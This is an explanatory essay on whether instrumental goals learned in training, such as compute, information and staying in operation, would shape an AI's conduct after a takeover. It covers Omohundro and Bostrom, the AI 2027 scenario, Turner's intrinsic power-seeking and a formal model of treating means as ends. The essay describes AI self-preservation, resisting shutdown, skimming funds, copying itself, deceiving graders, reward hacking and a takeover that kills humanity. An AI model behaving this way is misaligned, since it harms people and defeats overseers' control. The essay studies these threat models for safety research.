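# Would instrumental goals learned in training shape what an AI does after it gains control?

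## Means, ends and what changes when an AI is in control

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same means. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that works toward something over many steps and chooses its own actions. Whether it has to prove a theorem or run a warehouse, it will usually do better with more computers, better information and no interruptions. Since the late 2000s, researchers have warned that this could push capable systems toward a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's main decisions and resources, against human wishes. What such a system would do afterwards is a separate question. With no rivals or overseers left, it might keep gathering resources and knowledge indefinitely, or it might treat them as tools and turn to something else. The value of the resulting future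 depends partly on which of these it does.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to get something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building AI that far exceeds human ability, illustrate the difference in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People manufacture plastic because it is useful, not because they deeply love making it, but they want fun and delicious food for their own sake.

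Wanting something as a means can look exactly like wanting it as an end from the outside. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To tell which, one would have to break the link between vegetables and health, for example by offering her ice cream that was just as good for her. She would switch to the ice cream if she had been eating vegetables only for her health, but would keep choosing vegetables if she enjoyed them more.

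*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, uses "motivation" as a modelling term. An AI has a motivation toward a result if we can predict its decisions by supposing that it favours actions it expects to bring that result about. Saying that an AI "wants" something in this sense need not imply that it has feelings.

### Goals that help with almost anything

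A convergent instrumental goal is an instrumental goal that helps with a wide range of terminal goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew up an early and influential list. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, makes the case with a robot that only plays chess:

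- It would try to understand and improve itself, because a better algorithm pays off in every later game, and a careless change could damage its goals.
- It would make its goals explicit, as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), so that later versions of itself kept to them.
- It would try to act consistently. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel.
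- It would guard its utility function from alteration, since a robot with another goal would play less chess, and would guard its measure of success from corruption.
- It would protect itself, because a robot that someone has switched off plays no chess.
- It would acquire space, time, energy and matter, and use them efficiently, because more of them allows more of nearly anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter list, with more attention to the exceptions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named five candidates:

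- Self-preservation lets an agent keep working toward a goal that lies in the future. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy.
- Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present terminal goals, because an agent that loses them will stop serving them. An agent might still change a goal deliberately, for instance to make a promise credible.
- Cognitive enhancement improves decisions, provided that the gain exceeds the cost. The larva of the sea squirt fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain, for which it has less use.
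- Technological perfection turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition supplies the inputs. With mature technology an agent could convert matter and energy into almost anything, including defences and backups.

Bostrom paired this list with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals training would produce. In the argument, it counters the assumption that a very intelligent system would come to share human values simply by being intelligent. If terminal goals are that hard to foresee, convergent instrumental goals are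 among the few things about such a system that an outsider might still predict. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weak points in the framework, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) and the messiness of human motivation.

Neither list gives enough argument to show that an AI would pursue a goal because it is useful. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of that step, separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026): that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and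 the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal but doubts that it is much use for prediction. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a formal version of the claim for idealised agents.

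### What reinforcement learning selects

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about agents that already have goals and work out what would serve them. Today's systems get whatever goals they have from training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine what it does. It attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm then changes the numbers to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing earns a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the circuit.

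This procedure never specifies what the system should want. It shapes behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. The essay considers a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a rating from another model. An agent could score as well as possible because it wanted reward itself, because it had some distant goal and performed well to gain influence later, or because it had several narrow motives, such as liking both passing tests and good ratings. Since all three would earn the same reward, which one develops depends on other influences, such as what the network learned before reinforcement learning began or which motives it can represent most simply. Nobody can yet reliably predict the result.

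Training may produce an intrinsic drive, which is a pull toward something for its own sake that developed because the thing was useful as a means. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) suggests curiosity as a candidate, because learning important things is so often useful, and a drive to accumulate resources for the same reason. *AI 2027*, the scenario that the forecast accompanies, also describes training that gives a model "drives" toward effectiveness and knowledge. Omohundro used the word for instrumental goals. His chess robot protects itself because it has worked out that surviving lets it play more chess, and it need not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom found "drive" misleading for such goals and pointed out that nobody speaks of a human drive to file tax returns, although filing them serves many human goals.

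### An AI trained on long coding and research tasks

Suppose a company trains an AI to repair large programs, run experiments and look for faster algorithms, and each task takes days. Kokotajlo's forecast describes a system trained on related work, although most of its training tasks are much shorter and only a tiny portion last a week. That system's training mixes video games, mathematics and coding problems with records of real AI research, and automated systems do almost all of the scoring.

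Over many thousands of tasks, three habits raise this AI's score. It reserves more computing power than it needs, so a failed experiment does not end the project. It gathers information about an unfamiliar system before changing anything, so it makes fewer mistakes. It also keeps itself running, by saving its work and avoiding whatever crashed it last time, so it finishes tasks that it would otherwise have lost. The company never set out to reward these habits themselves, which are ordinary good practice for a careful human engineer.

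### Power as a means and power for its own sake

An AI might seek power as a means to some other goal, or it might want power for its own sake. These motives have different causes, and an AI could have both. An AI seeks power as a means only if it can recognize that power would help in its current situation. Wanting power for its own sake requires only that gaining power, or something like extra computing capacity, repeatedly helped the AI succeed in the past and that training reinforced the wrong goal. An argument that an AI would have one motive therefore doesn't show that it would have the other.

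Not everyone accepts this distinction. When the researcher Alex Turner proposed in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that AI agents might come to prefer power intrinsically, on top of any instrumental reasons, the writer Gwern replied that the two looked like the same thing. Gwern argued that any sensible agent buys a little spare computing power just in case, much as people buy insurance, and that a component inside the agent that "intrinsically" favours doing so is no more remarkable than a muscle that contracts on command, since deliberation has to stop somewhere. Turner answered that he meant the agent as a whole, and that the circuits were not carrying out part of a larger plan. Gwern did not find this answer intelligible, and the exchange ended there.

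For the period before a takeover, Gwern seems to me largely right on the substance.

While people can still switch an AI off or deny it hardware, it will pursue computing power, information and continued operation whether it values them as means or as ends, because they are useful for nearly everything. Either way, it may also see the same reasons to hide that pursuit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on training, argues more generally that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on the motive behind it.

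A takeover weakens the link between the means and whatever the means were for, as the healthy ice cream did for Alice, but it does not cut the link all at once. Bostrom argued that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest resources far beyond it, if only to build stronger defences and calculate better uses for what it had. Expansion alone would therefore be weak evidence of the AI's motives, and how it used its gains would be better evidence.

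An AI that wanted computing power only as a means would eventually give it up. If its goal were to fill the universe with diamond, for example, it would have no reason to keep a computer whose material would be more useful as diamond. An AI that valued computing power for its own sake would go on building computers even when it had nothing left to compute. Bostrom noted that in the standard formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. An AI that gathered information only as a means would therefore stop once no discovery could change its plans, while a curious one would keep going. Yudkowsky and Soares use the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why a robot with no fear of death would still avoid an oncoming truck. They add that the same robot might readily sacrifice itself if that were the best way to deliver the coffee. A robot that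 valued survival for its own sake would be more reluctant.

### Four positions

Each of the main positions implies what would happen to an AI's pursuit of computing power, information and continued operation once it has control.

- The means become ends, and the AI fills the future with more computers, more data and more copies of itself, crowding out everything else.
- The means stay means, and the AI uses all three in the service of other goals, which decide what the future contains.
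- The drives persist and carry something of worth, because a civilisation that goes on learning and growing would hold part of what people value even if no people had chosen it.
- Training need not produce such drives at all, so the three habits may remain habits of good engineering, tied to the tasks that called for them.

The positions differ on whether learning turns means into ends. This is a disagreement about how neural networks generalise, which experiments can address at least in part. The positions also differ on whether the resulting drives would outlast a takeover. A powerful AI might engage in reflection, the examination and revision of its own goals, and decide that a drive left over from training was a nuisance. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies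 mixed into their terminal goals, but suggest that an AI with a basic drive toward curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation of what is worth finding out. So someone can accept that training produces drives and still hold that other goals will decide the outcome.

People who agree completely about the AI's psychology can still disagree about how much a future shaped by these drives would be worth. Some expect the drives to crowd out everything else, and others expect them to contain something valuable. They disagree partly over value fragility, the thesis that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values produces a future with almost no value.

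## The view that useful means become ends and take over the future

An AI that learned to gather computing power and information to do its tasks might end up gathering them for their own sake. If it then took control of the world, no further purpose would limit how much it gathered. *AI 2027* gives an unusually detailed account of how this could happen. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

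*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. Agent-3 writes code better than any human programmer, and its successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese competitor, and Agent-4's drives determine what happens to the Earth.

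The authors describe the scenario as one of many possible futures and call their account of what goes on inside the AIs speculation. The scenario is useful mainly because it is specific enough for readers to pick out the step they doubt.

### How an AI could lose the purpose and keep the pursuit

In the story, the process begins with a network that learns to predict text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of author and gives it a fairly good grasp of human concepts. OpenBrain then trains it to play one character all the time, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. As a result, Agent-3 starts out with roughly the character its developers wanted.

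Then comes what the authors call agency training, which is reinforcement learning on tasks that the system must carry out by itself. Kokotajlo has in mind tasks that take the AI the equivalent of half an hour or more, and regards the training behind early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 as a baby version. During this training the AI's relation to its means changes in four steps:

1. The AI learns that acquiring information, accumulating resources and impressing people all help it to complete tasks. At this stage it pursues them as means. Its reasoning runs backwards from the purpose: a good assistant finishes the job, and finishing the job takes more computing power.
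2. This reasoning, which the authors call backchaining, uses computation. An AI that works out every time why spare capacity would serve its user has less left for the task than one that simply reserves the capacity.
3. The reasoning also gets in the way occasionally. It might lead the AI to decide that a user would not want it to take so much, for example, when taking it would have earned a higher score.
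4. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so it gradually favours going straight to the means. The backchaining becomes rarer until it almost never happens, and the pursuit carries on without it.

The AI now wants information and resources for their own sake, or at least does so in a growing range of situations.

The argument is appealing because reasoning about whether a means is useful has so little effect during training. If more computing power nearly always helps, then working out whether it will help nearly always gives the same answer. A network that skipped this step would behave the same way with less computation, and the scoring would give no advantage to a network that kept it.

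Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about AIs that scheme, meaning that they perform well in training only to serve a long-term goal of their own. Such an AI must also reason that good results are worth pursuing only as long as they help with that goal. If it never uses this reasoning in training, the reasoning might atrophy, leaving the AI to want whatever got it selected. But that would be a high score or something close to it, not more computers. An AI that lost its original purpose could therefore develop various fixations, and the argument alone doesn't explain why it would fixate on resources rather than reward.

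The process might also stop halfway. Kokotajlo describes an AI that retains its official purpose but develops a strong bias toward keeping its options open. The bias began as a rule of thumb that served the purpose and has become hard to dislodge. This AI would go on accumulating resources unless doing so plainly clashed with its official goals. Kokotajlo compares it to a company with a humanitarian mission that grows to ten times its size. Most of the new staff work on things like products, communications and legal matters, so the company makes products and money by default. Its leaders still cite the mission to justify their decisions, and the words of the mission still mean what they always did.

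The future in the scenario requires the AI's original purposes to weaken, even if its means have completely become ends. An AI that wanted computing power for its own sake could still care about being honest and harmless, and it would then have to balance these goals. In *AI 2027*, the original purposes weaken largely through reinterpretation. The AI comes to treat a convenient turn of phrase as not really dishonest, or reasons that it is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest, not simply honest, and is therefore allowed to lie when a task requires it. Such changes raise its score whenever the graders cannot tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest.

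Kokotajlo offers two reasons why further training might not correct this. Goals probably change far more in the first tenth of training than in the rest, and an AI may at some point learn to show its graders what they want to see, whatever its goals are. After that, more grading does little to change those goals. *AI 2027* compares the AI at this stage to a teenager who smiles and nods through lectures on politics and morality and keeps the same opinions.

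### Turner's argument

For more on how a means might become an end, the scenario's authors refer readers to Turner, whose argument for intrinsic power-seeking takes a shorter route. It does not need an AI that first reasons about its purpose and later stops. Training rewards power-seeking actions often enough that the AI comes to favour power in general. Turner set the argument out in 2024 as six premises:

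1. People will configure AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The circuits that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the AI itself, and not only for the user.

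Turner concluded that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In a shorter, more cautious version for a forum of alignment researchers, Turner gave both the last premise and the conclusion "a decent chance".

The first five premises are easy to accept if "power" includes such things as money and spare computing capacity. The argument depends mostly on the sixth. If an AI rents extra machines, finishes a user's project and earns a high score, the score is the same whether the AI wanted the machines for the project or for itself, so training could strengthen either motive. Turner recognised this, and hoped that developers could find training signals based on activity inside the network, where the two motives might look different. But because the score is the same for both motives, Turner needs some further reason to think that networks learn the selfish one more easily before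 concluding that it is probable rather than just possible.

Turner suggested that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them, comes from training on human ratings, and that power-seeking could arise in the same way. People rate answers more highly when they like them, and many training tasks involve such ratings, so a chatbot that tries flattery will get higher ratings. If so, a by-product of scoring can spread well beyond the cases that produced it, as the argument requires. The analogy is weaker evidence that an AI would come to want something for its own sake, since a chatbot could flatter people out of habit without valuing their approval.

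Turner also described how such an AI might behave. In a mild case, it reserves a little more computing power than it needs, bargains too hard, and skims some of the money it earns for a user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the theft, each decision would pass for an honest mistake. In a severe case, the AI copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original. It explains that its current setup is vulnerable to interruption and that a backup would serve the user better, and it may even believe this. Turner stressed that such an AI need not have a grand plan and might care a good deal about people, but would keep finding reasons to hold a few more resources.

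Gwern objected, partly in response to Turner's predictions, that none of this differs from the ordinary prudence of a capable agent. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar settings in ways that did not look like parts of a larger plan. He expected both to hold for systems built within three years. Gwern replied that both already seemed true, and that one would expect them of any flexible agent that relies on useful rules of thumb. An agent without such rules would give up when a price rose slightly or keep working on hardware it knew to be faulty, and would be useless. So even if Turner's predictions come true, that will not show he was right about the motive.

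Turner replied that the agent just seeks power, with no wider plan behind it. This made no sense to Gwern, but another participant in the discussion suggested a difference one could look for. An AI that had often succeeded by gaining power might overdo it, and keep accumulating power when the best plan was to use what it had.

This seems the most promising way to make Turner's distinction concrete, although the test would be hard to apply. Reserves, like insurance, look wasteful in most years, so we could call an AI's reserves excessive only if we knew how large a sensible reserve would be. The test should become easier as the dangers shrink, because an AI that kept adding to its reserves when almost nothing could threaten it would be hard to describe as prudent.

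### How likely the scenario's authors think this is

Agent-4's goals were chosen, without confidence that they were right, from a range of possibilities that became the *AI Goals Forecast*. In it, Kokotajlo gives six hypotheses about what a system like Agent-3 would pursue. The first is that it follows the company's written specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The second is that it follows what the developers intended, even where the document fails to capture it, and the third is that it follows some distorted version of either. The fourth is that it pursues reward. The fifth is that it pursues proxies, which are things that went along with reward in training, or convergent instrumental goals, which he treats as a special kind of proxy. The sixth covers everything else, including moral views the AI reasons its way to and roles it picks up from science fiction.

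Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might develop something like boredom, in addition to curiosity and a drive to accumulate. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, and an agent that leaves them to try something new will tend to do better, so training could produce a dislike of repetition. If an AI that only wanted more computers gained control, it might build the same one over and over, while an AI that also disliked repetition would have some reason to vary what it built.

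Kokotajlo notes, against his own suggestion, that convergent goals are "somewhat specific" compared with the other proxies an AI could learn. A network might learn to pursue almost anything that accompanied success. In one experiment, trainers always put the cheese near the top-right corner of a maze, and a small network learned to head for that corner. Kokotajlo also imagines an AI that played thousands of video games in training and later gets distracted from its work by any number on the screen that looks like a score.

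One could reply that a score counter helps only in games, whereas information and resources help almost everywhere. This difference could matter because, as Redwood Research suggests, training may reinforce a widely applicable pattern of thought in more situations than a narrow one. But the same reasoning would favour a desire for reward, which applies to every training task. Kokotajlo also points out that the goals the company intended would earn high scores in training too, so anyone who expects convergent goals to prevail over the intended ones has to explain why.

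Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely it was that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

| What guides Agent-3 | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
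| Proxies or convergent instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted balance of several goals | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The estimates of 50%, 80% and 50% for proxies or convergent goals are easy to overinterpret. The row covers proxies, such as the corner of the maze and the score counter, as well as convergent goals, such as knowledge and power. Several goals can feature prominently at once, which is why each column adds up to far more than 100%. The estimates also concern Agent-3, which in the scenario ends up with a distorted version of its specification. Convergent goals become dominant only in Agent-4, after much heavier training.

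Lifland later gave a figure for the narrower claim that the AIs would adopt convergent instrumental goals as terminal ones. In an August 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, he said that the authors had forced themselves to make a specific prediction (*50*, 2026). He recalled that they had given this one "maybe 10% or 20%", though he had forgotten the exact number. This figure does not revise the table, and the authors do not seem to have published a revision. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that they had picked a goal that didn't seem totally crazy and had no obviously likelier alternative, Lifland said that this sounded about right.

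Even the people who worked this view out most fully think it is probably false as a specific prediction. They consider it one of the better guesses in a field where every specific guess is unlikely. Even at those odds, the view is worth taking seriously because of what would follow if it were true. But the high numbers near the bottom of the table also count against a future in which one kind of drive crowds out everything else. All three authors thought it at least 80% likely that the AI would pursue different goals in different situations, and such an AI might value some things that have nothing to do with resources.

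### Agent-4's drives

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training, in which huge teams of copies work together on long research and engineering projects. It ends up with mostly the drives of a zealous engineer, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly, making programs run faster, and budgeting computing power and other scarce resources well. Training also consistently reinforces some less explicit drives toward knowledge, curiosity and power.

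In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland define gaining power as increasing one's ability to accomplish a wide range of possible goals, so they do not mainly mean political power. In a technical setting, it could mean securing more of the specialised chips that AI systems run on. They suggest that the drive to do this might then generalise to settings where it would look more like gaining power in the usual sense. The scenario depends on this step, which is a large one because an AI could try to get more chips on a shared cluster and still take no interest in governments.

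Both training and interaction among its copies shape Agent-4. The copies run so fast that the collective goes through about a decade of its own history in two months, during which ideas can spread among the copies and change. Groups of copies that don't protect their influence and resources tend to lose out to groups that do, as happens with companies and bureaucracies. This competition could favour expansion even if training had given no individual copy a strong desire to expand.

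Agent-4 treats its specification roughly as a chief executive treats regulations, complying only as far as necessary. By this point, honesty and harmlessness have become rules it follows to stay trusted, and knowledge and resources have become goals it pursues for their own sake.

### What the drives build

In the ending where the race continues, Agent-4 builds a successor to make the world safe for Agent-4. This successor gains the trust of the American government, and in 2029 it strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which also has its own goals. A joint AI that serves them both then replaces them, while humans believe that it serves humanity. Robot factories spread until people are in the way. In mid-2030 the joint AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, hunts down the survivors with drones, and scans the victims' brains for storage.

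By 2035 the AI's machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites around the sun. Datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth and produce highly successful research. Creatures bred to resemble humans, about as close to us as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like spaces all day, excitedly approving every readout they see. All that remains of the old world is a memory bank holding the genomes of animals and plants and scans of some of their brains.

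Almost everything in this picture corresponds to something that training rewarded. The satellites and datacentres satisfy the drive for resources, and the laboratories and colliders satisfy the drives for knowledge and impressive research. Kokotajlo and Lifland list impressing automated evaluation systems among the things Agent-4 did often in training, and the creatures in the offices are presumably there for a similar reason. In training, approval was supposed to show that the work was good. These creatures approve of everything, so their approval is no evidence of good work, but it would still satisfy a drive toward approval.

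The AI has a use for creatures like us but would kill us first, because real people would disapprove of much of what it was doing. Its drives involve people only as sources of approval and as things to know about, and tame substitutes can provide the approval while brain scans provide the knowledge. This future satisfies the drives because training did nothing to preserve the connection each one originally had to people. For example, OpenBrain wanted research because it expected people to use the results, but Agent-4 wants the research even if nobody is left to use it.

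Kokotajlo and Lifland are less sure about the killing than the story suggests. They think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care to some extent about the well-being or preferences of humans. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, although many of those who wrote the scenario had been close to 50% at the time. He reasoned that keeping people alive would require very little of such an AI and would slow its industrial growth only slightly, so even a little concern for them might be enough.

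The view that means become ends does not depend on human extinction, though. People could survive in some corner of the solar system, perhaps comfortably, and that would matter enormously to them, but the AI could still turn nearly everything else into laboratories and computers.

### The three habits after a takeover

The AI from the earlier example, trained on long coding and research tasks, had learned to reserve extra computing power, to investigate unfamiliar systems before changing them and to keep itself running. On this view, each habit would become a drive, something the AI wanted even when it didn't help with a task. What the AI did after a takeover would then depend on exactly what it had come to want, and the loss of its original reasons doesn't determine what that would be.

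Suppose training rewards an AI for keeping some spare computing power for its experiments. As long as the AI wants computing power for the experiments, they limit how much it needs. Someone who holds this view can argue that if the AI comes to want computing power for its own sake, that limit disappears and it will always want more. But training rewarded keeping a margin, and the AI could keep that habit for no further reason and still be content with a fifth more than its current work requires. It would then leave most of the solar system alone unless something else gave it a vast amount of work to do. The desire for computing power would take over the future only if the AI had learned to want ever more of it, rather than just some to spare. Training on tasks that last a few days may never separate the two desires, since on a busy cluster an AI with either one would keep asking for machines.

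An AI that first investigated systems in order to change them safely might come to value information for its own sake, and could then study them with no plan to change them. It might build colliders and run experiments whose results it never used, and it might store the brains of people it had killed as one more unfamiliar system to study. Because curiosity has to be about something, a future shaped by it would probably contain more variety than one shaped by a desire for computers alone.

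The habit of staying in operation may be the one that changes most. Individual copies of Agent-4 have no drive to preserve themselves, although one might expect an AI that had learned to avoid crashes to develop one. OpenBrain routinely shuts copies down during research, and a copy that resisted would delay the work. Only the collective, and sizeable groups within it, try to survive. The same could easily be true of the AI in the example. It was rewarded for saving its work and finishing the task, whether or not the copy that finished was the one that had started. After a takeover, it might therefore delete copies of itself without hesitation while guarding its archives, its projects and the organisation that carried them on. It would have a use for backups on other planets and for defences against threats that might never arrive, and these would compete with the laboratories for material.

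## A worked model of treating a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues built a very small model in which an AI that wants a means for its own sake goes badly wrong, even though it cares far more about what the means was for. They had in mind an AI that learns its goals from people and mistakes some of their means for ends. An AI whose own training left it with a drive for computing power would be a different case, but much of the arithmetic, which is simple enough to do by hand, is the same.

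### Three states and two actions

At every step the agent is in one of three states and chooses either to move or to stay.

- The common state is worth 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, ε, and otherwise remains where it is.
- The instrumental state is worth −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on to the terminal state, which always works.
- The terminal state is worth M, a large number. Whatever the agent does there, it is back in the common state on the next step.

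The model is roughly like a mountaineer who waits in the valley for good weather, spends a miserable night at a high camp, reaches the summit and goes back down to wait again. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step over the long run, and the best plan is always to move. If the summit reward M is 20 and the chance of good weather at each step, ε, is 1/100, she waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the camp, with a reward of −1, and one on the summit. The cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst plan is to climb to the camp and stay there, which earns −1 per step forever.

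### Reward and value

The reward of a state is what the state is worth in itself. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from the current step onward if it acts as well as possible. Because the process never ends, a plain sum of rewards would grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues subtract the best long-run average reward from the reward at each step before adding them up.

From the camp, the mountaineer collects −1 and then 20 before she is back in the valley. Subtracting 0.19 for each of the two steps leaves about 18.6, which is how much better it is to be at the camp than in the valley. The same calculation gives 19.8 for the summit. The camp has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is almost as high as the summit's because it is one step from the summit.

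Conflation means mixing the two quantities up. If r is the true reward, V\* the value and r̂ the mistaken reward that the agent maximises, then

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*

where β, the degree of conflation, lies above 0 and goes up to 1. At β = 1 the agent treats value as if it were reward. The full definition also allows r̂ to be multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, since neither changes which plan is best.

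### What a small bonus does

Now add a bonus that makes the camp look worth 1 instead of −1, and leave everything else alone. This corresponds to a β of about 0.1. The summit still looks twenty times as good as the camp. Whether the bonus does any harm depends on how long the mountaineer has to wait in the valley:

| | ε = 1/100 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a cycle | 102 steps | 17 steps |
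| Apparent reward per step from cycling | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Apparent reward per step from staying at the camp | 1 | 1 |
| What the agent does | stays forever | keeps cycling |
| True reward per step | −1 | 1.12 |

When waits are long, the agent compares 1 per step for staying at the camp with 0.21 per step for the cycle, so it never leaves the camp. The same bonus has no effect when waits are shorter. The break-even point is ε = 1/19, where a cycle takes 21 steps and also appears to earn 1 per step.

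One of three plans is always optimal: staying in the valley, staying at the camp or cycling as fast as possible. The agent's behaviour therefore changes abruptly rather than gradually as β rises. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, it behaves perfectly until β reaches about 0.06 and then as badly as it can. With ε = 1/15, the switch comes at about 0.13.

With conflation, the bonus grows with the prize at the summit, because the camp is valuable only as the way to the summit. A bigger prize is therefore not a safeguard, as it would be if the bonus stayed fixed. With ε at 1/100, raising M without limit lowers the degree of conflation that is dangerous from about 6% to just over 1%.

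### The theorem and its conditions

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version (Theorem 1). For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough, an agent that maximises a reward with at least that much conflation will end up at the instrumental state and earn −1 per step. For a β of 0.1, their proof requires ε below 1/30 and M above 900, although the example above shows that much smaller prizes can be enough.

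The theorem shows that for a given degree of conflation, there are environments in which it is ruinous. It does not imply that slight conflation is ruinous in any particular environment. It also covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues leave a broader theorem to future work and think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

They suggest that the error is severe when the agent cannot often visit some high-reward states, while other states have high value and are easy to revisit but give well below the average reward. One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist were rewarded for each short success, it might keep arranging short successes and never cure anyone, because a cured patient leaves and brings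 in no more reward.

In another example, people want an AI to switch itself off, and it gets a small reward for each step toward doing so. The AI might then stay on to keep taking those steps. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it would stay on because it had misread the goal of shutting down.

### How learning from people's choices can cause the error

Developers often train a reward function on people's choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the standard method assumes that people favour the clip with more reward. But people also care where a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that is looking for treasure and loses a little reward with every step. Most people would prefer two steps toward the treasure to one step into a dead end, though the two steps lose more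 reward. Someone watching chess clips may likewise favour those in which the opponent loses a queen, even though that person only wants to win.

Theorem 2 covers the simplest comparison, where each clip shows a single move and both moves begin in the same state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states where the moves end. The standard method treats the difference between those values as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant, so β is 1.

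Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state world. An agent that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100 and 1.08 when it is 1/15, so shorter waits no longer help. The person in this proof makes no mistakes and knows the exact value of every state, so the error comes entirely from how the method interprets the person's choices. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and the damage depends on the mixture.

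Marklund and Van Roy propose a theoretical remedy, a method that learns a reward function and a value function together. They prove that under certain assumptions it recovers the right reward even if the person has false beliefs about the world. If someone gave the dead end a high value because they wrongly thought it led to the treasure, the method would not infer that they wanted to reach the dead end for its own sake.

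### A ladder in an Atari game

The best-known illustration comes from video games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games using a learned reward instead of the game's score. In one test, they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three of the games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it shuffled left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding.

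Marklund and colleagues read the ladder as a case of conflation, since the predicted reward was high as the agent climbed. The behaviour fits their model well, but the cause is less certain. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), present the ladder as the result of human choices. In most of the Atari experiments, however, a program made the choices by comparing the true scores of the clips, without anticipating anything. Another explanation, from Ibarz and colleagues, is that the learned reward was imprecise about timing, which an agent could exploit in some games.

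Their experiments with human judges are better evidence that people's ideas about means get into a learned reward. In Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. Judges also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

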